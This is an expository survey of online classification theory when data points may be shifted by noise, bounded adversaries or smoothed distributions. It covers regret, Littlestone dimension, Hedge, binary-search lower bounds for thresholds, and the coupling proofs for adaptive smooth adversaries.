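# Online learning when each data point may be shifted: models, bounds and limits

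## Online prediction and the ways a data point can be shifted

Online learning is the part of machine-learning theory that deals with prediction one item at a time. For example, a spam filter marks a message as spam or not, and the user's correction shows whether the mark was right before the next message arrives. Classical statistics would assume that the messages come independently from one fixed distribution. Online learning theory drops that assumption and aims for guarantees that hold even if an opponent picks every message to make the filter fail.

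Such guarantees exist for some kinds of prediction rule but not for others, including one of the simplest, a cut-off on a line. But to defeat cut-offs, an opponent has to place each data point with unlimited precision, so much research studies opponents with less control. In some models, the learner receives a shifted version of the original point, because noise moved it, an opponent altered it within limits, or a person changed their own data to get a better decision. In others, the opponent chooses only a distribution, which has to stay close to a known one, and the point is drawn from it at random.

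### The protocol and regret

The game lasts T rounds. Write x_t for the data point of round t and y_t for its label, which is 0 or 1. In the basic version, with no shifts yet, a round goes as Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, describe it:

1. The adversary, meaning whoever chooses the stream, shows the learner x_t.
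2. The learner, an algorithm, states a probability p_t of answering 1.
3. The adversary reveals y_t, and the learner pays |y_t − p_t|.

The loss in round t is the probability that a learner who answers 1 with probability p_t gets the label wrong. A deterministic learner can only answer 0 or 1, so its loss is 1 for every error. The adversary may know p_t but never the result of the learner's coin toss.

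No learner can predict labels that come from fair coin tosses, so the theory grades a learner against a fixed class H of rules. On a realizable stream some rule in H makes no error at all, and the natural measure is the mistake bound: the largest number of errors that any such stream can force. The agnostic case makes no assumption about the labels. There the measure is regret, the learner's errors minus those of the comparator, the best fixed rule in hindsight. With ŷ_t for the learner's answer and 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

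regret = Σ_t 1[ŷ_t ≠ y_t] − min over h in H of Σ_t 1[h(x_t) ≠ y_t].

The learner succeeds if regret grows more slowly than T, because its average disadvantage per round then shrinks to nothing.

In the agnostic case the learner must randomize its predictions, even if H contains only two rules. Suppose the two rules disagree at a point x. The adversary can show x in every round and choose the label opposite to a deterministic learner's prediction, so the learner errs T times. Exactly one of the two rules errs in each round, so the better one errs at most T/2 times, and the regret is at least T/2.

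Adversaries also differ in what they may react to. An oblivious adversary fixes its choices before the first round. An adaptive one may use everything that has happened so far, including the learner's past predictions. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, attach a different regret to each:

- oblivious: E[learner's errors] − min over h of E[errors of h]
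- adaptive: E[learner's errors − min over h of (errors of h)]

The comparator in the oblivious formula is the rule that does best on average over the randomness of the stream, while in the adaptive formula it is the rule that did best on the stream that occurred. Choosing the rule afterwards can only lower the comparator's average number of errors, so adaptive regret is always at least as large as oblivious regret. For example, let H contain the rules "always 0" and "always 1", and let fair coins decide the labels. Every learner errs T/2 times on average, and so does each rule, so the oblivious regret is zero. But the rule that matches the more frequent label after T tosses errs only about T/2 − 0.4√T times on average. The adaptive regret is therefore about 0.4√T, or 40 errors in 10,000 rounds. The two formulas agree on a stream without randomness.

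### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two numbers measure how rich a class of rules is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the threshold rule h_θ labels a point on the real line 1 if it is at least θ and 0 otherwise. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but for two points a < b, no threshold labels a as 1 and b as 0, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. A class with finite VC dimension is learnable if the points are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

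An adversary can choose each point after seeing how the previous round went. The Littlestone dimension, from Nick Littlestone's 1988 work, accounts for this with a tree. Each internal node holds a point and has two branches, one for label 0 and one for label 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. It is at least the VC dimension, because any d points that the class can label in every way give a shattered tree of depth d, with the first point at the root, the second at both nodes of the next level, and so on.

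An infinite class can have a small Littlestone dimension. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of rules that output 1 at one real number a and 0 everywhere else. The dimension is 1, because a label of 1 at any point leaves only one possible rule, and one rule cannot match both labels at a second point. A learner that predicts 0 until its first mistake makes only that mistake, because it then knows a. Blanchard and Kpotufe note that the dimension is k if the rules may output 1 at up to k points.

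Littlestone proved that his dimension equals the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee on realizable streams. No deterministic learner can do better, because an adversary can walk down a shattered tree, always announcing the label the learner did not predict, and some rule in the class fits the whole path. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the bound. It keeps the set V of rules that fit every label so far. When a point x arrives, it splits V into the rules that answer 0 at x and those that answer 1, and it predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. After an error, V shrinks to the other part, which must have a smaller dimension than V had. Otherwise both parts would shatter trees of V's full depth d, and joining those two trees under a root labelled x would give V a shattered tree of depth d + 1. Each error therefore lowers the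 dimension of V by at least one, so the number of errors is at most the dimension of the original class.

Randomizing predictions can at best halve the expected number of mistakes. Filmus and colleagues show that on a random walk down a shattered tree, any learner's expected number of mistakes is half the expected length of the walk. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) extended Littlestone's theory to agnostic streams. Later work showed that the best possible regret in that setting is of order L + √(LT), where L is the Littlestone dimension, and Filmus and colleagues sharpened this by replacing T with the comparator's number of errors.

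### Hedge

When the class is finite, one short algorithm comes close to the best possible regret. It is Hedge, which goes back to Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, who were studying how to divide resources among a set of options. The learner gives each of N rules h_1, …, h_N a weight, initially 1. In round t it answers 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules that answer 1 at x_t. Once the label is out, it updates

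w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t} · exp(−η ℓ_{i,t}),

where ℓ_{i,t} is 1 if rule i erred in round t and 0 if it did not. The learning rate η sets how harshly an error counts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* proves that for every stream

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln N / T) turns the right-hand side into √((T/2) ln N).

With a thousand rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186 errors, under 2% of the rounds. A million rules raise it only to about 263, because the bound depends on N only through ln N. The formula for η requires the learner to know T. A learner that does not know T can use a rate that falls over time. For η_t = 2√(ln N / t), *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) gives a bound of √(T ln N) that holds for every T at once and is √2 times the bound for known T.

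Hedge cannot run directly on the class of thresholds because the class is infinite. It can run on a cover, which is a finite set of rules with a member close to every rule in the class. On [0,1], for example, every threshold θ is within 0.0005 of one of the 1,001 cut-offs 0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1. But two thresholds that close together still disagree on every point between them, and an adversary who can choose points freely can put every data point in such a gap.

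### Binary search against thresholds

The adversary exploits the gaps by binary search. It keeps an interval (a, b] of values of θ that fit all the labels so far, starting with (0, 1]. Each round it shows the learner the midpoint m. If the learner answers 0, the adversary announces 1, which means θ ≤ m, and the interval becomes (a, m]. If the learner answers 1, the adversary announces 0, which means θ > m, and the interval becomes (m, b].

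Suppose the learner predicts 0 at 1/2, then 1 at 1/4, then 0 at 3/8. The true labels are 1, 0 and 1, so the thresholds that fit all three rounds are those in (1/4, 3/8], such as θ = 0.3. This interval halves each round but never becomes empty, so a deterministic learner errs in all T rounds while some threshold makes no error. The midpoints form a shattered tree of any depth, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension although their VC dimension is 1.

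Randomising only halves the learner's worst-case number of errors. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin for each label and moves to the corresponding half of the interval. Whatever p_t the learner states, its expected error in that round is (p_t + (1 − p_t))/2 = 1/2. After T rounds it has made T/2 errors in expectation, while the comparator has made none. Guessing at random also gives T/2, so the learner gains nothing by using past data. The adversary can toss all its coins and write down the whole stream before the game begins, so it does not need to see the learner's predictions. Averaging over the coins shows that for every learner some fixed stream causes at least T/2 expected errors.

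The argument's weakness is that it requires the adversary to be extremely precise. After 50 rounds the interval is 2⁻⁵⁰ wide, which would be less than the diameter of a proton if [0,1] were a metre long. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, call it unreasonable to assume that a real opponent has such precision, and *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) also identifies it as the key assumption in the proof. Suppose the adversary can only name multiples of 0.001. Thresholds can label those points in only 1,001 different ways. A learner that follows the majority of the labellings still consistent with the labels seen so far eliminates at least half of them with every error, so it makes at most nine errors on a realizable stream, however long the game runs. Random noise also defeats binary search, even if the adversary can name any real number.

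### Who moves the point, what the learner sees, and where the comparator stands

When data points can be shifted, the basic protocol has many variants. Here z_t denotes the point the learner sees, and x_t still denotes the original. The models differ in three ways.

Models of shifted data differ in who or what moves the point, and why. In the noise model of Rakhlin and colleagues, the adversary picks x_t, and then a random displacement is added from a distribution that the learner knows. In Blanchard and Kpotufe's model, the adversary picks a distribution from a permitted collection, and the point is drawn at random from it. In *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026), the adversary chooses the shifted point, within limits. A point can also be shifted by a strategic agent, a person who wants a favourable answer, such as a loan applicant who pays off one credit card the week before applying.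 Noise has no aim, an adversary wants the learner to err, and the applicant wants a prediction of 1, whether or not it is correct.

Models also differ in what the learner sees and when. In the model of Rakhlin and colleagues, the learner commits to a probability distribution over rules before the noisy point exists, and then both sides see the moves and the noise. In Ashkezari's protocol, the learner receives z_t and predicts, and then the adversary reveals y_t and an x_t that could have turned into z_t. Other models never reveal the original point, so the learner must learn from shifted points alone. In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025), by contrast, the learner sees x_t unshifted, and the shifts are used only in counting the comparator's errors. With strategic agents, the learner must fix its rule first and the agent moves in response,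 so the rule partly determines the data the learner gets.

The last question is on which point to judge the comparator. It could be the original x_t, the shifted z_t, or every point that x_t might have become. The last option gives the robust comparator, whose loss in round t is

max over z in U(x_t) of 1[h(z) ≠ y_t],

where U(x_t) is the set of allowed shifts of x_t. A single allowed shift with the wrong answer is enough for a charge, whether or not that shift took place. Take the threshold at θ = 0.4, an original point x_t = 0.45 with label 1, and shifts of up to 0.1. On the original the threshold is right. If the point moves to z_t = 0.37, it is wrong on the shifted point. Under the robust count it is wrong in either case, because 0.37 was within reach.

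The choice of comparator changes how much a regret bound guarantees. The robust loss is at least as large as the loss on z_t, and at least as large as the loss on x_t whenever the point may be left unshifted. For the same learner on the same stream, regret against the robust comparator is then the smallest of the three. A bound on it implies little about the other two unless some rule in the class makes few robust errors.

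### Measuring a shift

The models must also limit how far a shift may go. For single points, the simplest limit is a distance, ρ(x_t, z_t) ≤ γ, where ρ is a metric on the space of points. This allows x_t to be shifted anywhere in the ball of radius γ around it. More generally, a model can assign each point x an arbitrary allowed-shift set U(x). For example, U(x) = [x, x + γ] lets values rise but not fall, while for texts U(x) can list a few permitted edits.

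Where the adversary chooses a distribution P, the limit compares P with a reference distribution Q. Let p and q be their densities.

- Density ratio: P is σ-smooth if P(A) ≤ Q(A)/σ for every set A, or equivalently if p/q never exceeds 1/σ. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1, and σ = 1 forces P = Q.
- f-divergence: D_f(P‖Q) = ∫ f(p/q) q, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The choice f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Both are infinite if P puts mass where Q has none.
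- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½∫|p − q|. It is the f-divergence with f(r) = |r − 1|/2, and it runs from 0 to 1.
- Wasserstein distance: W(P, Q) = min E[ρ(X, Z)], where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing a random X with distribution P and a random Z with distribution Q. It is the least average distance that mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

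The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can be arbitrarily small while their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value. Let Q put all its mass on one point x, and let P put all its mass on x + γ, where γ > 0. All the mass moves a distance γ, so the Wasserstein distance is γ. But the set A = {x} has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P, so the total variation distance is 1 however small γ is. The table compares this pair with three others, all easy to compute from the definitions.

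| P | Q | Largest density ratio | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at x + γ | All mass at x | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | γ |
| Uniform on [0, σ] | Uniform on [0, 1] | 1/σ | ln(1/σ) | 1 − σ | (1 − σ)/2 |
| Uniform on [0, 1], but a share ε of the mass sits at ½ | Uniform on [0, 1] | ∞ | ∞ | ε | ε/4 |
| Mass 1 − ε at 0 and mass ε at distance M | All mass at 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ε | εM |

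A bounded density ratio also bounds the other f-divergences in the list. If P is σ-smooth, its total variation from Q is at most 1 − σ, its Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ln(1/σ) and its chi-squared divergence is at most 1/σ − 1. The converse fails, as the third row shows. There, P is within ε of Q in total variation but has no finite density ratio, so an adversary can put a share ε of the points exactly where it wants. Some distances between distributions are therefore too weak to help the learner.

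In the last row, total variation is small but Wasserstein distance can be large. For example, ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000 give a total variation of 0.01 and a Wasserstein distance of 10. This requires a large space. On [0,1], mass can move a distance of at most 1, so the Wasserstein distance never exceeds the total variation.

The Wasserstein distance relates limits on single points to limits on distributions. If every point moves by at most γ, the distribution of the moved points lies within Wasserstein distance γ of the original one. The converse fails because the Wasserstein distance is an average. On [0,1], a limit of 0.01 allows every point to move by 0.01, but it also allows 1% of the points to move from one end of the interval to the other while the rest stay in place.

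## Random noise added to the adversary's point

Binary search beats every learner of thresholds because the adversary can put each point exactly where it wants. Rakhlin and colleagues took that precision away by adding random noise after the adversary has chosen. Each round of their game has four steps:

1. The learner fixes a probability distribution over the rules in H.
2. The adversary picks a centre x_t and a label y_t. It may use everything that happened in earlier rounds.
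3. Chance draws a displacement s_t from a noise distribution that the learner knows, independently of everything before. The point becomes z_t = x_t + s_t.
4. The learner draws a rule from its distribution and pays 1 if the rule gets the label of z_t wrong. Both sides then see all the moves and the noise.

Regret also counts the comparator's errors on the noisy points, so when noise makes a label wrong for every good rule, both the learner and the comparator incur an error. Rakhlin and colleagues note that their upper bounds also hold if the learner sees z_t before it predicts, as in the basic protocol.

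### Restricted adversaries

Noise is one of several limits on the adversary that the paper treats with the same tools. A restriction specifies, for every round and every history of points, the set of distributions from which the adversary must choose:

- Worst case: any distribution, including one with all its mass on a single point.
- Independent data: one fixed distribution in every round.
- Constrained: any distribution on the points that meet some condition, such as lying within δ of the previous point.
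- Noisy: the noise distribution, centred wherever the adversary likes.
- Hybrid: a fixed distribution for the point, with a free choice of label.

The value V_T of the restricted game is the expected regret when both sides play optimally. The class is learnable under the restriction if V_T grows more slowly than T.

Whether restricting the adversary helps depends on the class of rules. Suppose rules and points are vectors of length at most 1, and the loss is their inner product. If the adversary can move by at most δ per round, Rakhlin and colleagues show that V_T is at most 2δ√(2T), so the game is easy when the adversary moves slowly. The same limit does not help with thresholds, because the adversary can run a binary search inside an interval of length δ. Its steps are never longer than δ/4 and keep shrinking, but it still forces T/2 expected errors.

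### From the value of the game to random signs

By definition V_T is a chain of T minimizations and T maximizations, with the learner moving first in every round. The minimax theorem simplifies it. In a zero-sum game where both sides may randomize, and under some technical conditions, it makes no difference which side has to reveal its distribution first. Applying this to every round lets the adversary announce its distribution and the learner respond with the best rule for it. The value becomes the largest possible expectation of

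Σ_t (smallest expected loss of any rule in round t) − (total loss of the comparator),

where the expected loss in round t takes the past as given. No learning algorithm appears in this expression. It depends only on the class and on the random processes that the restriction allows. The price is that a bound on V_T proves that a good learner exists without saying how to build one. The same analysis shows that the adversary has an optimal strategy that ignores the learner's past predictions, though it may still react to where the noise sent earlier points.

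The learner's best response in each round loses no more, in expectation, than the comparator would. Regret is therefore at most the comparator's total expected loss minus its actual loss, which is a measure of how lucky the comparator was. Any single rule's luck over T rounds is of order √T, but the comparator is the luckiest rule in a possibly infinite class. Random signs measure how lucky that can be. Let ε_1, …, ε_T be independent fair signs, +1 or −1, and let ℓ_t(h) be the loss of rule h in round t. For a process P that satisfies the restriction, the distribution-dependent sequential Rademacher complexity is

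R_T(H, P) = E[ max over h in H of Σ_t ε_t ℓ_t(h) ],

and Rakhlin and colleagues prove that V_T is at most twice its largest value over all allowed P. A class has high complexity if, for most sign patterns, some rule errs mainly in the rounds with a plus sign. "Sequential" means that later points may depend on earlier signs. In each round the process draws two candidate points from the same distribution, and the sign decides which of the two enters the history.

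For independent data, the points do not depend on the signs, and the formula reduces to the classical Rademacher complexity, which is of order √T for thresholds. In the worst case, the points can follow a binary search directed by the signs. Some threshold then errs in exactly the rounds with a plus sign, so the complexity is T/2. The hybrid adversary picks every label, but the points come independently from a fixed distribution. V_T then lies between one and two times the classical complexity, which shows that thresholds are hard because the adversary controls the points.

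### The 2011 bound for thresholds

Let the noise be uniform on [−γ/2, γ/2], so that it has width γ and moves no point by more than γ/2. For thresholds on [0,1], Rakhlin and colleagues obtain

V_T ≤ 2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

The proof cuts the interval into cells of width γ/T³, narrow enough that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, no two noisy points share a cell. Any labelling that some threshold gives to the noisy points then also comes from a threshold at a cell boundary, so it is enough to consider T³/γ thresholds instead of the infinite class. For one fixed threshold, each term of the signed sum has mean zero given the earlier terms, and the sum exceeds u with probability at most exp(−u²/(2T)). Adding up these probabilities over all the boundary thresholds gives the bound.

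With 10,000 rounds and γ equal to one millionth, the bound is about 1,009 errors. The written proof omits the factor of 2 in the complexity bound, and restoring it would roughly double this figure. The result still holds, because a more direct argument gives a smaller number than either figure.

### A direct proof with Hedge

The direct argument runs Hedge on a coarser grid of thresholds, placed at 0, γ/T, 2γ/T and so on up to 1. Let θ be the best threshold in hindsight and g the grid value just below it. The rules h_θ and h_g disagree only on points between g and θ, so using g instead of θ adds at most one error for each noisy point in the grid cell containing θ.

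The noise limits how many such points there can be. The density of z_t is at most 1/γ wherever the centre lies, so a given cell catches z_t with probability at most (1/γ)(γ/T) = 1/T. This holds in every round, whatever happened before. The probability that the cell catches the points of k particular rounds is then at most T^{−k}, and there are at most T^k/k! ways to choose k rounds. Hence

P(at least k points fall in a given cell) ≤ (T^k/k!) · T^{−k} = 1/k!,

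even if the adversary is adaptive.

When T = 10,000 and γ = 10⁻⁶, the cells are 10⁻¹⁰ wide, so the grid has about 10¹⁰ rules, and Hedge's regret against the best of them is at most √(5,000 · ln 10¹⁰) ≈ 339. The probability that any cell contains 16 or more points is at most 10¹⁰/16! ≈ 0.0005. So with probability above 99.9%, the best rule in the grid makes at most 15 more errors than the best threshold, and Hedge's regret against the best threshold is at most 354, compared with an expected 5,000 without noise.

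The proof doesn't use the labels, so the result holds even if the adversary chooses y_t after seeing the noisy point. A lower bound on γ is enough for the learner, because a finer grid than necessary raises the regret only very slightly. The learner also doesn't have to store 10¹⁰ weights, because two grid thresholds with no past point between them have made the same errors and so have the same weight. After t rounds there are therefore at most t + 1 different weights.

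On realizable streams the learner does far better. Rakhlin and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing the adversary's sequence to this case, in a 1993 paper by Posner and Kulkarni on learning functions of bounded variation. For thresholds, suppose the learner always uses the midpoint of the interval of values of θ that fit the labels so far. Every error at least halves the interval, so the learner makes at most 34 errors while it is wider than 10⁻¹⁰. After that, each noisy point lands inside the interval with probability at most 1/10,000, which adds at most one expected error over the rest of the game, for an expected total of at most 35.

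### How small the noise can be

Rakhlin and colleagues say that even noise "exponentially small in T" makes the problem learnable. This is because the bound depends on γ only through its logarithm. The table gives the direct bound for 10,000 rounds, with the allowance for the grid set so that the bound holds with probability above 99.9%.

| Noise width γ | Grid rules | Hedge's regret | Cost of the grid | Direct bound | 2011 bound |
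|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁶ | 263 | 12 | 275 | 912 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 339 | 15 | 354 | 1,009 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁶ | 429 | 20 | 449 | 1,138 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 · 10⁴⁷ | 739 | 41 | 780 | 1,656 |

The last row is the case γ = e^{−√T}, for which regret grows like T^{3/4}. Regret is sublinear only if ln(1/γ) grows more slowly than T, so γ = 2^{−T} is too small. No learner can avoid this limit, because the noise barely affects the adversary's binary search until the interval of remaining thresholds is narrower than the noise. The search takes about log₂(1/γ) rounds to reach that point, and the learner makes half an error per round on average. This adds up to only about 10 errors for γ = 10⁻⁶, but about T/2 for γ = 2^{−T}.

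### Halfspaces

In d dimensions, Rakhlin and colleagues consider halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The points lie on the unit sphere, and the noise is uniform on a square patch of the sphere with side γ. They state

V_T = O( √(dT(ln(1/γ) + (3/(d−1)) ln T)) + v_{d−2} · (1/γ)^{3/(d−1)} ),

where v_{d−2} depends only on the dimension. For fixed d and γ this is of order √(T ln T), so halfspaces are learnable. However, the second term is a power of 1/γ, and the bound therefore does not extend to exponentially small noise. With d = 4 and γ = 10⁻⁶, that power alone is a million, a hundred times the number of rounds in the example above.

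The counting argument for thresholds suggests that the second term is unnecessary. Describe each halfspace by the unit vector perpendicular to its boundary. Two halfspaces whose vectors are within η of each other disagree only on points in a strip of width about 2η along the boundary. Noise of side γ puts a point in that strip with probability at most a constant times η/γ, where the constant may depend on d. Choosing η as a small enough multiple of γ/T brings this down to 1/T, and the 1/k! bound applies again. A cover of the sphere at that scale needs about (CT/γ)^{d−1} vectors, for a constant C that also depends on d. Hedge's regret is then about

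√( (d−1)(T/2) ln(CT/γ) ),

and the cover adds only a term of order dln(T/γ). This bound does allow exponentially small noise. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, credit the 2011 paper only with the result for one-dimensional thresholds. Their own regret bounds for halfspaces are also logarithmic in the size of the perturbation, and they hold for a wider class of adversaries.

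### Why the noise must come last

These guarantees fail if the adversary knows s_t when it picks x_t. It can then choose x_t = m − s_t, so that the noise moves the point exactly to the midpoint m of its interval, and the learner's expected number of errors is again T/2. An adversary that controls the noise can do the same. The noise must also be fresh in every round. If the same random displacement were used throughout, the adversary would learn it in round 1 and cancel it from round 2 onwards.

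Partial knowledge of the noise does much less damage than full knowledge. If the adversary knows in advance only which interval of length δ contains s_t, then s_t is still uniform on that interval, so the bound holds with δ in place of γ. In the running example, an adversary that could predict the noise to within a thousandth of its width would raise Hedge's regret only from 339 to 387.

The noise must be spread out as well as unpredictable. Suppose s_t is +γ/2 or −γ/2 with equal probability. The adversary confines its search to an interval shorter than γ and always chooses x_t = m − γ/2. Half the time the point lands exactly on m, and the search advances. Otherwise it lands at m − γ, below every threshold still in play, and the adversary announces the label 0. The comparator never errs, while the learner errs at least T/4 times on average, however large γ is.

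Haghtalab and colleagues describe an adversary subject to spread-out noise as having bounded precision, because it cannot be sure of hitting the interval once the interval is narrow enough. The direct proof uses only the fact that the density of z_t never exceeds 1/γ, which is how their more general model is defined, so the shape of the noise does not matter as long as this bound holds. For example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation r has a density of at most 1/(r√(2π)), so it gives the learner the same guarantee as uniform noise of width about 2.5r.

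## Distributions of bounded density around a known reference

A more general model drops the noise and directly limits the density of the distribution from which each point is drawn. The learner knows a reference distribution Q. In each round, a σ-smooth adversary picks a distribution P_t whose density is at most 1/σ times that of Q, and a point z_t is drawn from P_t. The learner sees z_t and predicts its label, then the adversary announces the label, which may depend on z_t. An oblivious adversary fixes every P_t in advance, so the points are independent.

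*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) treats σ as a scale between two familiar cases. At σ = 1 every point comes independently from Q, and as σ falls towards 0 the adversary approaches the unrestricted one, against which thresholds cannot be learned. The model belongs to smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice although it takes exponential time on rare contrived inputs.

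### Noise as a special case

Suppose the adversary picks a centre in [0,1] and chance adds uniform noise of width γ. The noisy point lies in [−γ/2, 1 + γ/2], so let Q be the uniform distribution on that interval, with density 1/(1 + γ). The density of the noisy point is at most 1/γ, which gives σ = γ/(1 + γ), or about γ when γ is small. With independent noise of width γ in each of d coordinates, both densities become d-th powers, and

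σ = (γ/(1 + γ))^d.

For γ = 0.1 this is about 0.09 on the line but 3.9 · 10⁻¹¹ in ten dimensions.

A σ-smooth adversary can also choose distributions that noise around a centre does not allow. With σ = 0.01 on [0,1], it may use the uniform distribution on any set of total length 0.01, even one made of a thousand scattered pieces. The definition also applies where adding noise makes no sense, such as on a finite list of texts. If Q is uniform on n items, every distribution on them is 1/n-smooth, so an adversary with σ = 1/n is unrestricted.

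### Covers and oblivious adversaries

A known Q lets the learner replace an infinite class H by a finite one. Write D for the VC dimension of H. A theorem of Haussler's provides a cover of at most (41/ε)^D rules such that every h in H has a proxy h′ in the cover with Q(h ≠ h′) ≤ ε. Call the set of points where h and h′ disagree a disagreement region. Its probability under any σ-smooth distribution is at most ε/σ, so one cover serves against every distribution that the adversary may choose. The learner runs Hedge on the cover, and

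regret ≤ (Hedge's regret on the cover) + max over h of (number of points in the disagreement region of h and h′).

The second term, the error added by the cover, needs care because it contains a maximum. Each region catches few points on average, but the comparator is the best rule for the points that occurred. Let H contain every rule that answers 1 at finitely many points of [0,1] and 0 elsewhere, with Q uniform. The rule "always 0" is then a perfect cover, because it disagrees with each rule in H with probability zero. But if the points are drawn from Q and the labels are fair coin flips, every learner errs T/2 times on average, while the rule in H that answers 1 at exactly the points labelled 1 never errs.

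This class has infinite VC dimension. If D is finite and the points are independent, VC theory shows that all the counts stay close to their expectations at once. The argument compares the stream with a second stream from the same distributions and swaps the two points of each round by a coin toss. It doesn't require the distributions to be identical, only that a swap in one round leaves the other rounds unaffected. Haghtalab and colleagues credit Haghtalab's 2018 thesis with the resulting bound for oblivious smooth adversaries, which is of order

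√(DT ln(T/σ)).

### What an adaptive adversary changes

When the adversary adapts, a swap in round 1 can change the distributions in all later rounds. After t rounds there are 2^t possible histories, and each may lead to a different next distribution, so the VC argument fails.

The counts can also stray far from their expectations, as an example from Haghtalab's thesis shows. The noise is uniform on (−1/4, 1/4), and the adversary chooses 1/2 as the first centre. If the first noisy point lands at or below 1/2, the adversary sets all later centres to 1/4, and otherwise to 3/4. All the points then fall on the same side of 1/2, so the share above 1/2 is either 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, although its expectation is 1/2. This is true for any number of rounds.

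A fixed cover may fail against such an adversary. The expected number of points that land in any one disagreement region is still at most Tε/σ. But there are infinitely many such regions in different parts of the space, and an adversary that sees where points land can aim later distributions at a region that already contains many. The comparator can then be the rule whose proxy errs in that region.

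For thresholds on a grid this danger does not arise, because every disagreement region lies inside one of finitely many grid cells. Haghtalab and colleagues' 2020 paper generalizes the cells to brackets. A bracket is a pair of functions f₁ ≤ f₂ that disagree with probability at most ε under Q, and it contains every rule that lies between them at all points. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of brackets that together contain all of H. Brackets for the rules also give finitely many fixed sets, each of small probability, that contain all the disagreement regions. An adaptive adversary hits any fixed set in each round with probability at most its Q-probability divided by σ, and adding up over finitely many sets controls the maximum. The regret is of order

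√(T ln N(σ/(4√T))).

Halfspaces in d dimensions have bracketing numbers of at most (d/ε)^{O(d)}, which is about the size of their covers. Haghtalab and colleagues prove similar bounds for polytopes and for classifiers defined by polynomials. But for other classes of finite VC dimension, the bracketing number can grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks. They did not settle whether an adaptive smooth adversary could make some class of finite VC dimension unlearnable.

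### The coupling

No such class exists. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved this by hiding the adversary's points among a larger number of independent ones. Their tool is a coupling, a way of generating two random processes together so that each keeps its own distribution. Suppose first that P_t is uniform on a set S with Q(S) = σ. The coupling produces z_t as follows:

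1. Draw k reference points r_1, …, r_k independently from Q.
2. Mark those that lie in S.
3. If there are marked points, pick one of them at random and call it z_t.
4. If there are none, draw z_t directly from P_t.

A point drawn from Q that lands in S is uniformly distributed on S, so z_t has distribution P_t whichever step produces it. Each of the k reference points misses S with probability 1 − σ, so the adversary's point is one of them except with probability (1 − σ)^k.

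The 2021 proof extends this to all σ-smooth distributions by writing them as mixtures of uniform distributions on sets of Q-probability at least σ. Block and colleagues point to a gap in that step for infinite domains and give a simpler construction that avoids it. They change only the marking rule: a reference point r gets a mark with probability σp(r)/q(r), where p and q are the densities of P_t and Q. Smoothness guarantees that this number is at most 1. A point from Q then lands in a set A and gets a mark with probability

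∫_A σ (p/q) q = σP_t(A),

so a marked point has exactly the distribution P_t, and the chance of a mark is again σ. No coupling can fail less often in general, because if P_t is uniform on a set of Q-probability σ, all k independent reference points miss that set with probability (1 − σ)^k.

In a game of T rounds, the adversary may look at all earlier points before it chooses P_t. But the reference points of round t come from Q whatever P_t is, and P_t affects only which of them get marks. All Tk reference points are therefore independent draws from Q, even though the adversary's own points may depend on one another in complicated ways. By adding up the failure probabilities, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain

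P(every z_t is among the reference points of its round) ≥ 1 − T(1 − σ)^k.

If T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, setting k = 1,840 makes the chance of failure about 9.3 · 10⁻⁹ in each round and 0.000093 over the whole game, just under 1/T. When the coupling succeeds, the adversary's 10,000 points are all among 18.4 million independent draws from the reference distribution. The learner never makes these draws, which are used only in the proof.

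### From reference points to a regret bound

Adding points to a stream can only raise the number in a disagreement region. Whenever the coupling succeeds, the cost of the cover is therefore at most the largest number of reference points in any disagreement region, and VC theory applies to those. Haghtalab and colleagues take k = 10 ln(T)/σ and combine the coupling with a known bound on such maxima to show that the regret is at most of order

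√(TD ln(T/(Dσ))) + D ln(T/(Dσ)),

apart from factors that grow like the logarithm of a logarithm. The algorithm is still Hedge on a fixed cover, so for classes of finite VC dimension the obstacle lay in the earlier proof and not in the method.

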